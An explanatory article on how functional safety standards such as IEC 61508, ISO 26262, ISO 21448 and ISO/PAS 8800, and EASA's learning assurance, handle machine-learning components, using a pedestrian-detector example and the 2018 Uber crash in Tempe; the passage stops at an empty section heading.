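# Functional safety and interpretability standards for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

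## What functional safety requires and why learned components do not fit

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its electronic and programmable components behaving correctly, which includes failing safely. A railway signal that turns red when its controller loses power is an example, but a fire wall is not, because nothing in it has to act. Engineers in most industries work from IEC 61508 or standards derived from it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published IEC 61508 in 1998, and the 2010 edition was still current in mid-2026. Car makers use a derived standard, ISO 26262, and process plants, railways and machine builders have their own. Airborne software comes under DO-178C, which was developed separately.

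All of these standards assume that people write down what a component must do and then check the design and code against it. Machine learning skips that step, because a learned component's behaviour comes from a model trained on data, not from written rules. Engineers use learned components mostly where they cannot write good rules, as in recognising people on a road or finding a runway in a camera image. Standards bodies have therefore had to consider what could replace the missing documentation. The candidates include control over the training data, large-scale testing, mathematical proof, monitors that watch the component in use, and interpretability, which is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works by examining the model itself.

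A similar argument arose in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace relays and many safety engineers doubted that software belonged in a safety system at all. They objected that software was harder to inspect than wiring, that its faults could stay hidden until a rare operating condition triggered them, and that it was too easy to change. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes IEC 61508 as the result of industry's work on those doubts. The solution was to impose discipline on how people write software, which worked because software, unlike a trained network, is written by people.

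### Hazards, failures and integrity levels

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In a washing machine, the spinning drum is a hazard. The door opening while the drum spins is a hazardous event, which may cause a wet floor or crushed fingers. Risk combines how likely the hazardous event is with how bad its consequences are.

The following sections use an emergency brake in a car as their example. A camera watches the road, a neural network decides whether there is a pedestrian in the car's path, and a short conventional program applies the brakes if there is. The brake can cause harm by failing to stop for a person, or by stopping hard for no reason when a lorry is close behind.

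A risk assessment assigns such events an integrity level, which grades the rigour required. Under IEC 61508, analysts rate four factors: the consequence of the event, how often and how long people are exposed, whether they can avoid the danger, and how probable the unwanted event is (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024, *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*). Together these determine a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. ISO 26262 uses severity, exposure and the driver's ability to control the situation to assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or "quality management" where ordinary good practice is enough. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), with A the strictest.

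Braband and Schäbe (2020) point out in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so a neural network gets its safety integrity level (SIL) by the same method as a relay. They would normally expect no SIL for an assistance system that a human can always override, but would certainly expect one for autonomous driving. The same pedestrian detector can therefore face light requirements when it assists an attentive driver and severe ones in a driverless taxi. Showing that the component meets its required level is harder than setting that level.

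For functions that work continuously, or that the system calls on at least once a year, IEC 61508 ties each level to a band of dangerous failures per hour:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in this many years of non-stop running |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

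Aviation aims for the far end of this scale, with a target for transport aircraft of no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik et al., 2026) states that the actual rate of fatal accidents in commercial aviation is within one to two orders of magnitude of this target.

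A number like that makes sense for a relay. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of them is steady, and a manufacturer can measure it. These are random failures, and the standard remedy is a second channel that keeps working when the first one fails. Systematic failures come from a mistake in the concept or the design, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. A second, identical channel is little use against them because it contains the same mistake. Klüver and colleagues describe the usual countermeasure as diversity, which means building the second channel differently, with other circuits or another software architecture, and preferably with other people.

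Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, and hourly failure rates are not much help. In principle, one could run a finished program long enough to show that it rarely fails, and the standards allow arguments from a record of use. According to Braband and Schäbe, this would take 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure is equivalent to a thousand cars driving day and night for 34 years with no changes to the software.

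So the standards instead require more work from developers, and more independent checking, as the level rises. For each stage of software development, IEC 61508 has a table that rates techniques as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended at each SIL. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, states that the plan for the final tests should be reviewed by an independent person at SIL 1, an independent department at SIL 2 and an independent organisation at SIL 3 and 4. It also reproduces an informal scale of rigour from the standard. R1, the lowest level, is testing based on judgement. R2 is testing against objective criteria, such as how much of the program the tests have exercised. R3 is systematic reasoning, such as formal proof. SIL 3 calls for R2 where it is available.

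Engineers use judgement to estimate what failure rate a given amount of effort will achieve. IEC (1997) warned in the first edition that selecting techniques from the tables does not by itself guarantee the required integrity. This approach is based on experience with programs that people wrote, reviewed and understood.

### The V-shaped process

The work follows a fixed sequence, which engineers draw as a V. Down the left side, they specify the software in increasing detail, from its safety requirements to its architecture, the system design, and the design of each module. They write the code at the bottom. Up the right side, they test single modules, then combined modules, then the whole system, and finally validate the software against the safety requirements. Each level of testing checks the software against the specification at the same height on the left, and engineers plan the tests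 when they write that specification, before there is any code to test.

In Lundteigen's example from a chemical plant, the requirement is that the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure. The architecture turns this into four statements: pressure readings arrive through a safety input module, a particular safety controller runs the shutdown logic, the trip command travels over the safety network, and an output module operates the valve. The detailed design then specifies that the reading comes from transmitter PT-101 on node 3, rack 1, card 2, channel 5, and gives the valve a similar address. Anyone can follow the requirement down to the lines of code that implement it, or follow a line of code back to the reason it exists. This traceability lets an assessor find the protection against each hazard and check the purpose of every piece of code.

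On the right side of the V, the 61508 Association's guide tells assessors to look for at least one validation case for every software safety requirement and for every mode of operation, including start-up, maintenance and foreseeable misuse. The validation plan must specify the input signals, expected outputs and pass/fail criteria.

Engineers use structural coverage to check whether the tests have missed part of the program. A tool records which parts of the code run during the tests. Statement coverage, the weakest measure, shows whether every statement ran. Decision coverage shows whether every branch went both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest measure in common use, also shows whether the tests demonstrated that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. DO-178C requires statement coverage at level C, adds decision coverage at level B,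 and adds the strictest measure at level A. If no test reaches a line, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Coverage is informative because each branch in a written program represents a case that somebody thought about, such as whether the pressure is above the limit.

### Where the pedestrian detector breaks the chain

Part of the emergency brake would go through this process without trouble. "Command full braking when a detected pedestrian is less than 1.5 seconds away" is a complete requirement, it leads to a few lines of code, and a tester knows what to try (1.4 seconds, 1.6 seconds, no reading at all). But the requirement assumes that the pedestrian has already been detected, and detection is the part that does not fit the process.

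The difficulty starts at the top left of the V, where requirements are specified. The detector must recognise pedestrians, and nobody can say in full what a pedestrian is. For the purposes of the brake, the category includes an adult walking upright, a child on a scooter, someone in a wheelchair, a mechanic kneeling beside a van and a man in a bear costume. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) discusses an earlier suggestion that such functions may be "inherently unspecifiable". People seem to learn everyday categories partly from examples, and rules capture them only in part. Some rules are still useful. A requirement that pedestrians be under nine feet tall will remove some false alarms, but it will not help the detector recognise the kneeling mechanic.

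In practice the training images take the place of the definition. Analog Devices' *desirable properties of software* quotes IEC 61508, under which a complete specification addresses all the safety needs and constraints passed down from earlier phases. A set of images cannot do that because it is always a sample. It is also hard to review. A reader may well notice that a written definition leaves out wheelchairs, but it is harder to notice that a million photographs leave them out, and the reader has to think of wheelchairs first.

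The next steps down the V are architecture and module design, where engineers divide the function into pieces small enough for a person to check. A neural network has an architecture of layers and connections, but Salay and colleagues call it more of a generic execution layer, because training puts the function into it. Even if researchers find something like a leg detector inside the trained network, it may not survive retraining, since slightly different images can rearrange the internal structure arbitrarily. Engineers normally handle a change by working out what it affects and repeating only those phases of the work. This method fails after retraining because they cannot treat any part of the network as unaffected.

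At the bottom of the V is the code. A simple network with one hidden layer computes

F(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ · φ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where x is the list of pixel values, φ is a fixed function, and v, w and b are numbers that training has set. The program is a loop that multiplies and adds. Larger networks have more loops. An assessor can trace each line to the requirement "compute this sum correctly" and can trace none to the requirement about pedestrians. Whatever the network has learned about pedestrians is spread over the numbers, often millions of them, and no engineer chose any of them for a reason that could go into a document.

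Structural coverage then becomes easy to achieve and gives the assessor almost no evidence. One photograph of an empty road runs every line of the loop. If φ contains a branch, as the most common choice does (it replaces negative values with zero), a handful of photographs will exercise both outcomes. If the same program is loaded with numbers from a network trained to find cats, the system no longer brakes for anyone, but the tests reach the same coverage because they are only checking the arithmetic, which was never in doubt. This loss of evidence matters most from SIL 3 upwards, where a coverage figure is part of what would make testing more than a matter of judgement.

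The tests on the right side of the V do not escape either. IEC (2000), the first edition's catalogue of techniques, describes how to choose data for a black-box test: use the specification to divide the possible inputs into classes, then test values inside the permitted range, outside it and at its limits. A pressure reading has limits. Among all possible camera images there is no known line with pedestrians on one side of it. What remains is to try the network on images held back from training and count the mistakes, and Valentin and colleagues observe that in practice assurance often comes down to this. They object that it cannot be enough. Under DO-178C, testing alone cannot show the absence of errors even for ordinary software, and a good score on a finite set of images does not separate a network that has learned what people look like from one that has latched on to something which tends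 to appear near them, such as a zebra crossing. (How many images or miles it would take to support a number from the SIL table is a statistical question with discouraging answers.)

The standards have no obvious place for a trained network's mistakes. Developers correct the faults they find in a conventional program, and the standards expect the finished product to be free of known dangerous ones. A trained network has an error rate, and Salay and colleagues say that one must assume it will fail periodically. Braband and Schäbe propose treating these errors as random failures and counting them towards the failure rate that the SIL allows for hardware. This needs care, because a frozen model, one whose parameters no longer change in use, gives the same answer to the same image every time. Its mistakes are systematic in the traditional sense, and a second copy of the network will miss the same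 child. The only randomness is in what the camera encounters on the road. Braband and Schäbe accept that their approach works only if the network makes no mistakes on its training data or if someone can calculate the error probability well. Simply counting errors is not enough, because some matter far more than others.

### What IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 had to say

The table of techniques for software architecture in IEC 61508 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" with no recommendation either way at SIL 1 and "NR" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. NR stands for "positively not recommended", which is milder than the ban people often report. Under the first edition, developers who use the technique anyway should set out their reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit artificial intelligence, but that edition kept the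 same ratings, as Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* confirms.

The description accompanying the row covers AI that forecasts and corrects faults in a running system, with rules that "might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these". Its references in the 2000 catalogue are a 1986 paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that reason from hand-written rules. The row stands next to dynamic reconfiguration, where a system rearranges itself after a failure. Braband and Schäbe read the two rows together and infer that the committee did not want a safety system to change its own behaviour unpredictably in response to a fault. On this reading, the row hardly applies to a pedestrian detector, which is part of the brake's normal function and does not change its behaviour in response to faults.

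Even deleting the AI row would bring the pedestrian detector no nearer to approval, because the main obstacle is the rest of the standard, as Lundteigen's own reasons show. She goes through properties that software should have under IEC 61508, including a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour, and finds a trained system hard to reconcile with each. Later official guidance identified similar problems. The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), lists the "non-existence of an a priori specification" and the limits of test coverage among the problems of verification, and has an annex on how the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI.

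ISO 26262 had no entry for AI, so Salay and colleagues asked how much of the standard still works if the component is a trained model. They used the 2011 edition, whose part on software lists 75 development techniques, and sorted the 34 that concern single units of software into three groups. Some apply unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. Fault injection also applies, since one can break a network's links or alter its weights. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which a reviewer follows the code step by step. About 40 per cent do not apply at all. A typical example is the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, since a trained model has nothing that corresponds to it.

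The 40 per cent figure is a crude measure because it counts every technique equally, including rules about variable names, which can be dropped without harm. Their more worrying finding is that the highly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged belong mostly to the lower ASILs, so the standard offers least where the risk is greatest. They proposed stating each technique by its purpose, so that a developer would have to make the component clear by whatever means is accepted for networks. They also wanted full specifications to remain compulsory wherever possible, and proposed partial specifications, requirements on the training data and fault tolerance for functions that cannot be fully specified, such as pedestrian recognition. They advised against end-to-end designs, in which a single network turns camera images into steering commands, because these leave no architecture to inspect.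 A sequel, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through the software part of the standard requirement by requirement and proposed new requirements where it found gaps. Aviation began a similar review with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which assessed whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning and outlined what a new standard would need.

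One problem Salay and colleagues found is that ISO 26262 counts a danger as a hazard only if a malfunction would cause the harm. A driver who overestimates the car's abilities and stops watching the road may die without any malfunction, so they recommended widening the definition to include such cases. The emergency brake raises the same difficulty more directly. The camera, chip and program may all work correctly, yet the network may still mistake the kneeling mechanic for a bag of rubbish. Engineers now call this a functional insufficiency, and the 2011 standard did not cover it.

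## What counts as a failure when nothing has broken

ISO 26262 distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, such as a cracked solder joint in the emergency brake's camera, or a line of code that has 0.15 seconds where the design specifies 1.5. An error is a difference between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the loss of intended behaviour caused by a fault, such as the brake staying off when a pedestrian is one second away. A fault can lie dormant for years, and an error does no harm if a later step corrects it.

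A network that mistakes a kneeling mechanic for a bag of rubbish makes an error even though it has no fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) recognises two kinds of functional insufficiency that can cause such an error. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the description of what the vehicle or component should do. For example, the description may omit the requirement that the brake react to people close to the ground. In a performance insufficiency, the description is adequate but the technology cannot meet it, as when a camera cannot pick out a dark coat at night.

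Specification and performance insufficiencies are hard to separate in a learned component, because the training images serve as much of its specification. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a blog post from a certification company, gives the example of a training set that lacks a certain kind of animal, which the company calls a specification insufficiency. If the images had included the animal and the network still missed it, that would be a performance insufficiency. If a network misses a kneeling mechanic after training on a million photographs that include a dozen of them, the failure could arguably be classed as either.

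Functional insufficiencies are also hard to separate from ordinary systematic failures. ISO/IEC TR 5469 repeats the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove. Retraining a network changes its design, so the missed mechanic seems to qualify. That reading is harder to support under ISO 26262, which starts from a fault. The distinction matters in practice because engineers find faults by comparing the product with its specification, whereas finding insufficiencies requires them to ask whether the specification and the technology are good enough for the road.

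### Triggering conditions and the four areas

ISO 21448 is the standard for that second kind of work. It covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. It applies where safety depends on how a vehicle perceives its surroundings through sensors and algorithms, including emergency braking and all levels of driving automation, from single assistance functions to driverless cars. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who starts reading because the car seems to be driving well.

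An insufficiency can be present in a car for its whole life without hurting anyone. It leads to harm only when there is a triggering condition. *Automotive Industry Insights*, published by the automotive standards association ASAM, explains this as a specific condition in a driving scenario that initiates a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event. For the emergency brake, it might be low sun behind a pedestrian, or a life-size photograph of a person on the back of a bus, which could make the car brake hard in front of a lorry. Analysts start from the specification and the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the component is designed to work, and look for conditions that could set off a hazardous reaction. They use what they find to improve the design and plan the tests.

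The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves safely in them:

| | The brake responds safely | The brake responds hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know the scenario | Area 1: an adult crosses at noon | Area 2: low sun hides a child until the last second |
| Developers do not know the scenario | Area 4 | Area 3 |

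The bottom row has no examples because it covers scenarios that nobody has identified yet. Developers shrink area 2 by improving the design or narrowing the ODD, such as by switching the function off when the sun is low. Area 3 is harder to shrink because developers must first find its scenarios through long road trials, simulation and randomly varied tests. Any hazardous scenarios they find move into area 2 for treatment.

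Nobody can show that area 3 is empty, so under the standard, developers set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and gather evidence that they have met it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles on which companies base such a criterion. One is that the new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Another, "positive risk balance", is that it should prevent more harm than it introduces.

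Abbaspour and colleagues mainly argue that an integrity level is a poor guide to where insufficiencies matter. They analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. The perception software may wrongly judge a road to be suitable and switch the feature on. The usual hazard analysis rated this event "quality management", with no ASIL, because the driver remains responsible for the car. The SOTIF analysis of the same event found possible severe injuries and only normal controllability. In ISO 26262's table, that combination gets no ASIL only if exposure to the situation is low, whereas ISO 21448 calls for a closer look at the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that this risk was too high, so their example does not show how often components without an ASIL are dangerous. But it shows how a team could follow ISO 26262 correctly and never examine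 a dangerous one. A pedestrian detector that assists an attentive driver could easily be missed in this way.

### The Uber crash of March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then travelling at about 45 miles per hour and was more than 100 metres away from her.

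NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
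| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The changing labels did so much damage because the software predicted an object's path from its label and past positions, and discarded those positions whenever the label changed. After each relabelling, it therefore treated the woman as a new, stationary object with no history. If the label then held for a moment, the software assigned her the goal associated with it, which for vehicles and bicycles in a lane was to follow the lane. No predicted path crossed the car's before the last two seconds.

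Even a correct label would have been of limited help, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could project their path from their observed movement, but only while it kept recognising them as pedestrians. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had determined that a collision was imminent. It was designed to then hold back braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It also limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop, so braking had to begin a little over two seconds before impact to stop in time. If a collision was no longer avoidable,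 the system would sound a warning and slow the car gently, leaving hard braking to the operator. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information to brake earlier.

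The vocabulary of ISO 21448 fits these facts. The triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road between crossings. The unstable labels were a performance insufficiency, and the missing goal for such pedestrians was an insufficiency of specification. Crossing away from a crosswalk is common, so the standard's "unknown" areas must include things that everyone knows but the developers did not consider. The inattentive operator would count as foreseeable misuse. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its decision to remove a second operator from the cars and its rare checks on the remaining operators' behaviour.

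The case is an imperfect example of what is special about learned components. Unstable labels are a typical weakness of learned perception, but a programmer could write down the rule about discarding past positions, and a reviewer could question it. An engineer might fairly call the rule a design fault. Yet if the specification contained it, tracing the code back to the specification would only have confirmed that the code matched. The SOTIF question of what the car does when somebody crosses here would have exposed the fault. The brake's designers would need to ask that question about the conventional program as well as the network.

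### ISO/PAS 8800 and the chain from trigger to hazard

ISO 21448 discusses machine learning only in an annex. In December 2024, ISO published a separate 172-page document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It concentrates on machine learning but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks.

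Under its definition, which is narrower than most, an AI model draws inferences or makes predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) quote this definition in *What's Really Different with AI?* and approve of it, because the broad definitions in the EU's AI Act and several other ISO documents could cover almost any sufficiently complex rule-based program. The narrower definition covers the pedestrian detector but not the short program that applies the brakes. They also note that a model that keeps learning on the road may have to meet other requirements, but this does not affect the detector because it is a frozen model.

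ISO/PAS 8800 tailors parts of ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also applies more widely than ISO 21448. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance. This does not depend on a picture of the surroundings, so ISO 21448 does not apply, but ISO/PAS 8800 does. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar case, a learned estimate of a battery's remaining charge, and uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

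The document combines the two standards in one model of how harm occurs. A triggering condition activates either a fault or a functional insufficiency, which results in an AI error. The error can spread from one component through the AI system and may then cause hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In the emergency brake, the chain might begin with a mechanic kneeling beside a van. The network's training data included few kneeling people (the insufficiency), so it reports no pedestrian (the AI error). The braking program receives no detection and sends no command, and the car drives on towards the mechanic. A damaged memory cell that corrupts one of the network's numbers could lead to the same AI error. Because the braking program receives the same input in both cases, a safeguard placed after the network may protect against both, but preventing the fault and preventing the insufficiency require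 quite different work.

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, point out that the chain is more than an illustration, because the clauses on safety analysis require developers to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in it. (They go on to derive criteria for explanation methods from those clauses.)

An AI error does not always affect how the vehicle behaves. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of a stop-sign detector. One requirement is that the network correctly detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which there is one within 80 metres. The design tolerates errors in the remaining 5 per cent because each sign appears in many frames and the decision software can combine them. Uber's software, by contrast, threw away past positions, so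 a wrong label in one frame kept it from making proper use of the frames before it.

Hawkins also lists obligations that ISO/PAS 8800 puts on the team that builds the learned component. Each refined safety requirement must trace back to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption or critical scenario, or a possible cause of an insufficiency. If the component meets its requirements in only part of its input space, the team must tell the people who design the rest of the system. A detector that performs poorly on kneeling people could still be usable if someone adds a radar or limits the speed. Traceability therefore still links a requirement to the hazard it addresses and to test results, but no longer to a line of code.

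The other clauses cover the component's life cycle, from data and design through verification to operation, when developers collect field data and retrain the component if necessary. One annex analyzes gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, much as Salay and colleagues had done, and another lists explainability among the safety-relevant properties.

ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on what would make the risk acceptably low. The document instead offers principles that each project uses to build its own assurance argument. It also leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards, which critics have focused on. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the document assumes someone has already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle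 down into targets for the AI component, which is not the case for cars that drive themselves and call on a human only when they reach their limits. Nolte and colleagues likewise find no method in it for linking vehicle-level safety analysis to the analysis of the AI. This is a serious gap for the emergency brake, because an allowable error rate per image cannot be derived from a target for missed pedestrians per million kilometres alone.

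Large language models in vehicles have added to the difficulty. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) concludes that the measures in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for these models. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people want it to.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469: what the AI does and how well anyone can check it

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, applies to all industries and builds on IEC 61508. It covers three uses of AI: carrying out a safety function, controlling equipment that a conventional safety function keeps safe, and helping engineers design and develop a safety function.

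The report refines these uses into usage levels, which grade how directly the AI can affect safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example around the emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | The pedestrian detector |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty lens to a diagnostic program |
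| B1 | Only a development tool, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that writes part of the braking program |
| B2 | Only a development tool, with no automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety-related system, with an indirect effect on it | A learned cruise control that follows too closely, so that the brake has to act more often |
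| D | Outside the safety-related system, with separation that prevents any effect | A voice assistant for the radio |

The pedestrian detector is at level A1 because the car brakes on its output without a person confirming the decision. The level depends on the system's architecture, so the same network could be at a different level in another system. If it steered a driverless shuttle while a conventional radar brake guarded against collisions, it would be at level C, and the heaviest requirements would apply to the radar brake. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the equivalents of A1, A2 and C, but not the B levels, because it gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI.

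The second scale, technology class, classifies AI by how well existing safety methods apply to it. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, they cannot do so fully, but they can identify the properties the technology needs and find methods that together reduce the risk enough. In Class III, no such set of methods is known. The introduction to ISO/IEC TR 5469 attributes the difference to whether a known scientific relationship connects a function's inputs to its outputs. Where one does, the model can be transparent and reasonably complete, and engineers can show that it meets safety requirements. AI is often most attractive where no such relationship is known.

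There is no scientific theory of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so the detector cannot be in Class I. Whether it belongs in Class II or Class III depends on the available evidence. For technology outside Class I, the report suggests dividing the work into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it, and processing inputs into outputs. At each stage, developers choose case by case which properties they need, then choose methods and acceptance criteria to match. An A1 component in Class III would have no accepted route to approval, which gives a manufacturer a strong reason to argue for Class II or change the architecture.

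### What these documents oblige anyone to do

ISO and IEC documents are not legally binding on their own. They differ in whether they contain requirements and in how much consensus they reflect.

- **A technical report (TR)** only informs. It contains no requirements, so a company cannot conform to TR 5469 or violate it.
- **A publicly available specification (PAS)** can contain requirements, and a company that claims conformity must meet them. ISO uses this form when the market needs something quickly, and accepts a lower level of agreement. A PAS lasts three years and members can extend it once, to six, after which ISO must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. For ISO/PAS 8800 the limit is the end of 2030.
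- **A technical specification (TS)** can also contain requirements. Committees use it when a subject is still developing or when they cannot yet agree on a full standard.
- **An International Standard**, such as ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, has gone through the full process of drafts and national votes.

Contracts and regulations can make any of these binding in practice. Nolte and colleagues add that product-compliance laws typically require manufacturers to develop products in line with the state of the art, which standards help define. A manufacturer that ignored ISO/PAS 8800 might therefore have to justify that decision after an accident, even though no law required compliance.

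### Revisions under way in late 2026

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series succeeds TR 5469. As a technical specification, it will be able to set requirements, whereas TR 5469 could only describe options. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as the work of a joint group from the international committees for AI and for functional safety. The three uses of AI remain much the same. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples of application. It was at the committee-draft stage when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

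ISO/PAS 8800 is to become a series of full International Standards. On 16 March 2026, ISO abandoned an earlier proposal for a second part in the same provisional form, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October it registered two new projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any kind of AI, leaving machine learning and other specific methods to later parts. Work on two technical reports began on 2 June. One covers applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases, and the other, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, covers measurement.

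The older standards are changing too. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the British edition of ISO 21448, is current but under review, and the vocabulary for a new edition of ISO 26262 is at the working-draft stage. A third edition of IEC 61508 is in preparation, but the 2010 edition, including its row on artificial intelligence, applies until then.

China Radio International announced a further automotive project on 8 September 2026, in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*. Experts from China and the United States jointly lead the project, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. It is the first time China has led an international standard on automotive AI safety. The broadcaster gave no document number. The project may be the technical report on methods and metrics, which is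 the closest match by subject, but this is a guess. If it is that report, the result would not be binding.

Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said the aim is to turn general principles into measurable ones, and gave a maximum failure rate for automated driving of one incident per 10,000 operating hours. The project would then divide this rate among AI subsystems in different scenarios. The rate is ten times the upper limit for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508. If Li meant dangerous failures, automated driving would not qualify for any integrity level, so the number probably refers to failures that other safeguards would usually catch.

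## Learning assurance: controlling data and training in place of code

Under ISO/PAS 8800, each car project builds its own argument. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more specific. Its March 2024 concept paper lists numbered objectives that a company should expect to meet before the agency approves a product with a learned component. The objectives centre on learning assurance, which EASA defines as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component should then satisfy its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to inputs outside its training data, and be robust.

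The wording closely follows aviation's definition of development assurance, which covers errors in requirements, design and implementation. EASA replaced those three with the learning process. The assessor therefore checks three things instead of tracing requirements to lines of code: whether the developers described the operating conditions precisely, whether the data represent those conditions, and whether the team trained and tested the model in a controlled way. The reason, EASA (2026) explained in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, is that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

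Learning assurance supports a weaker claim than traceability does, namely that the component performs well enough across the conditions its developers declared, called the operational design domain (ODD). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the opening chapters of EASA's 2026 draft, reports that the agency now calls this declaration a "proxy" for traceability. The proxy fails if the developers describe the ODD badly, and much of the process therefore goes into that description.

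EASA tested its objectives on several real projects. One is a landing aid from Daedalean, a Swiss company that had helped the agency develop the idea in a joint study. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* described that study as the source of the first proposed guidelines of this kind. The landing aid is for general aviation, such as private planes, on hard runways in daylight and good visibility. Its only outside sensor is a forward-looking camera. A neural network finds runways in the picture, and the pilot selects one. The system then displays the aircraft's sideways and vertical deviation from the proper descent path, much as a radio-based instrument landing system does.

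### Two Vs make a W

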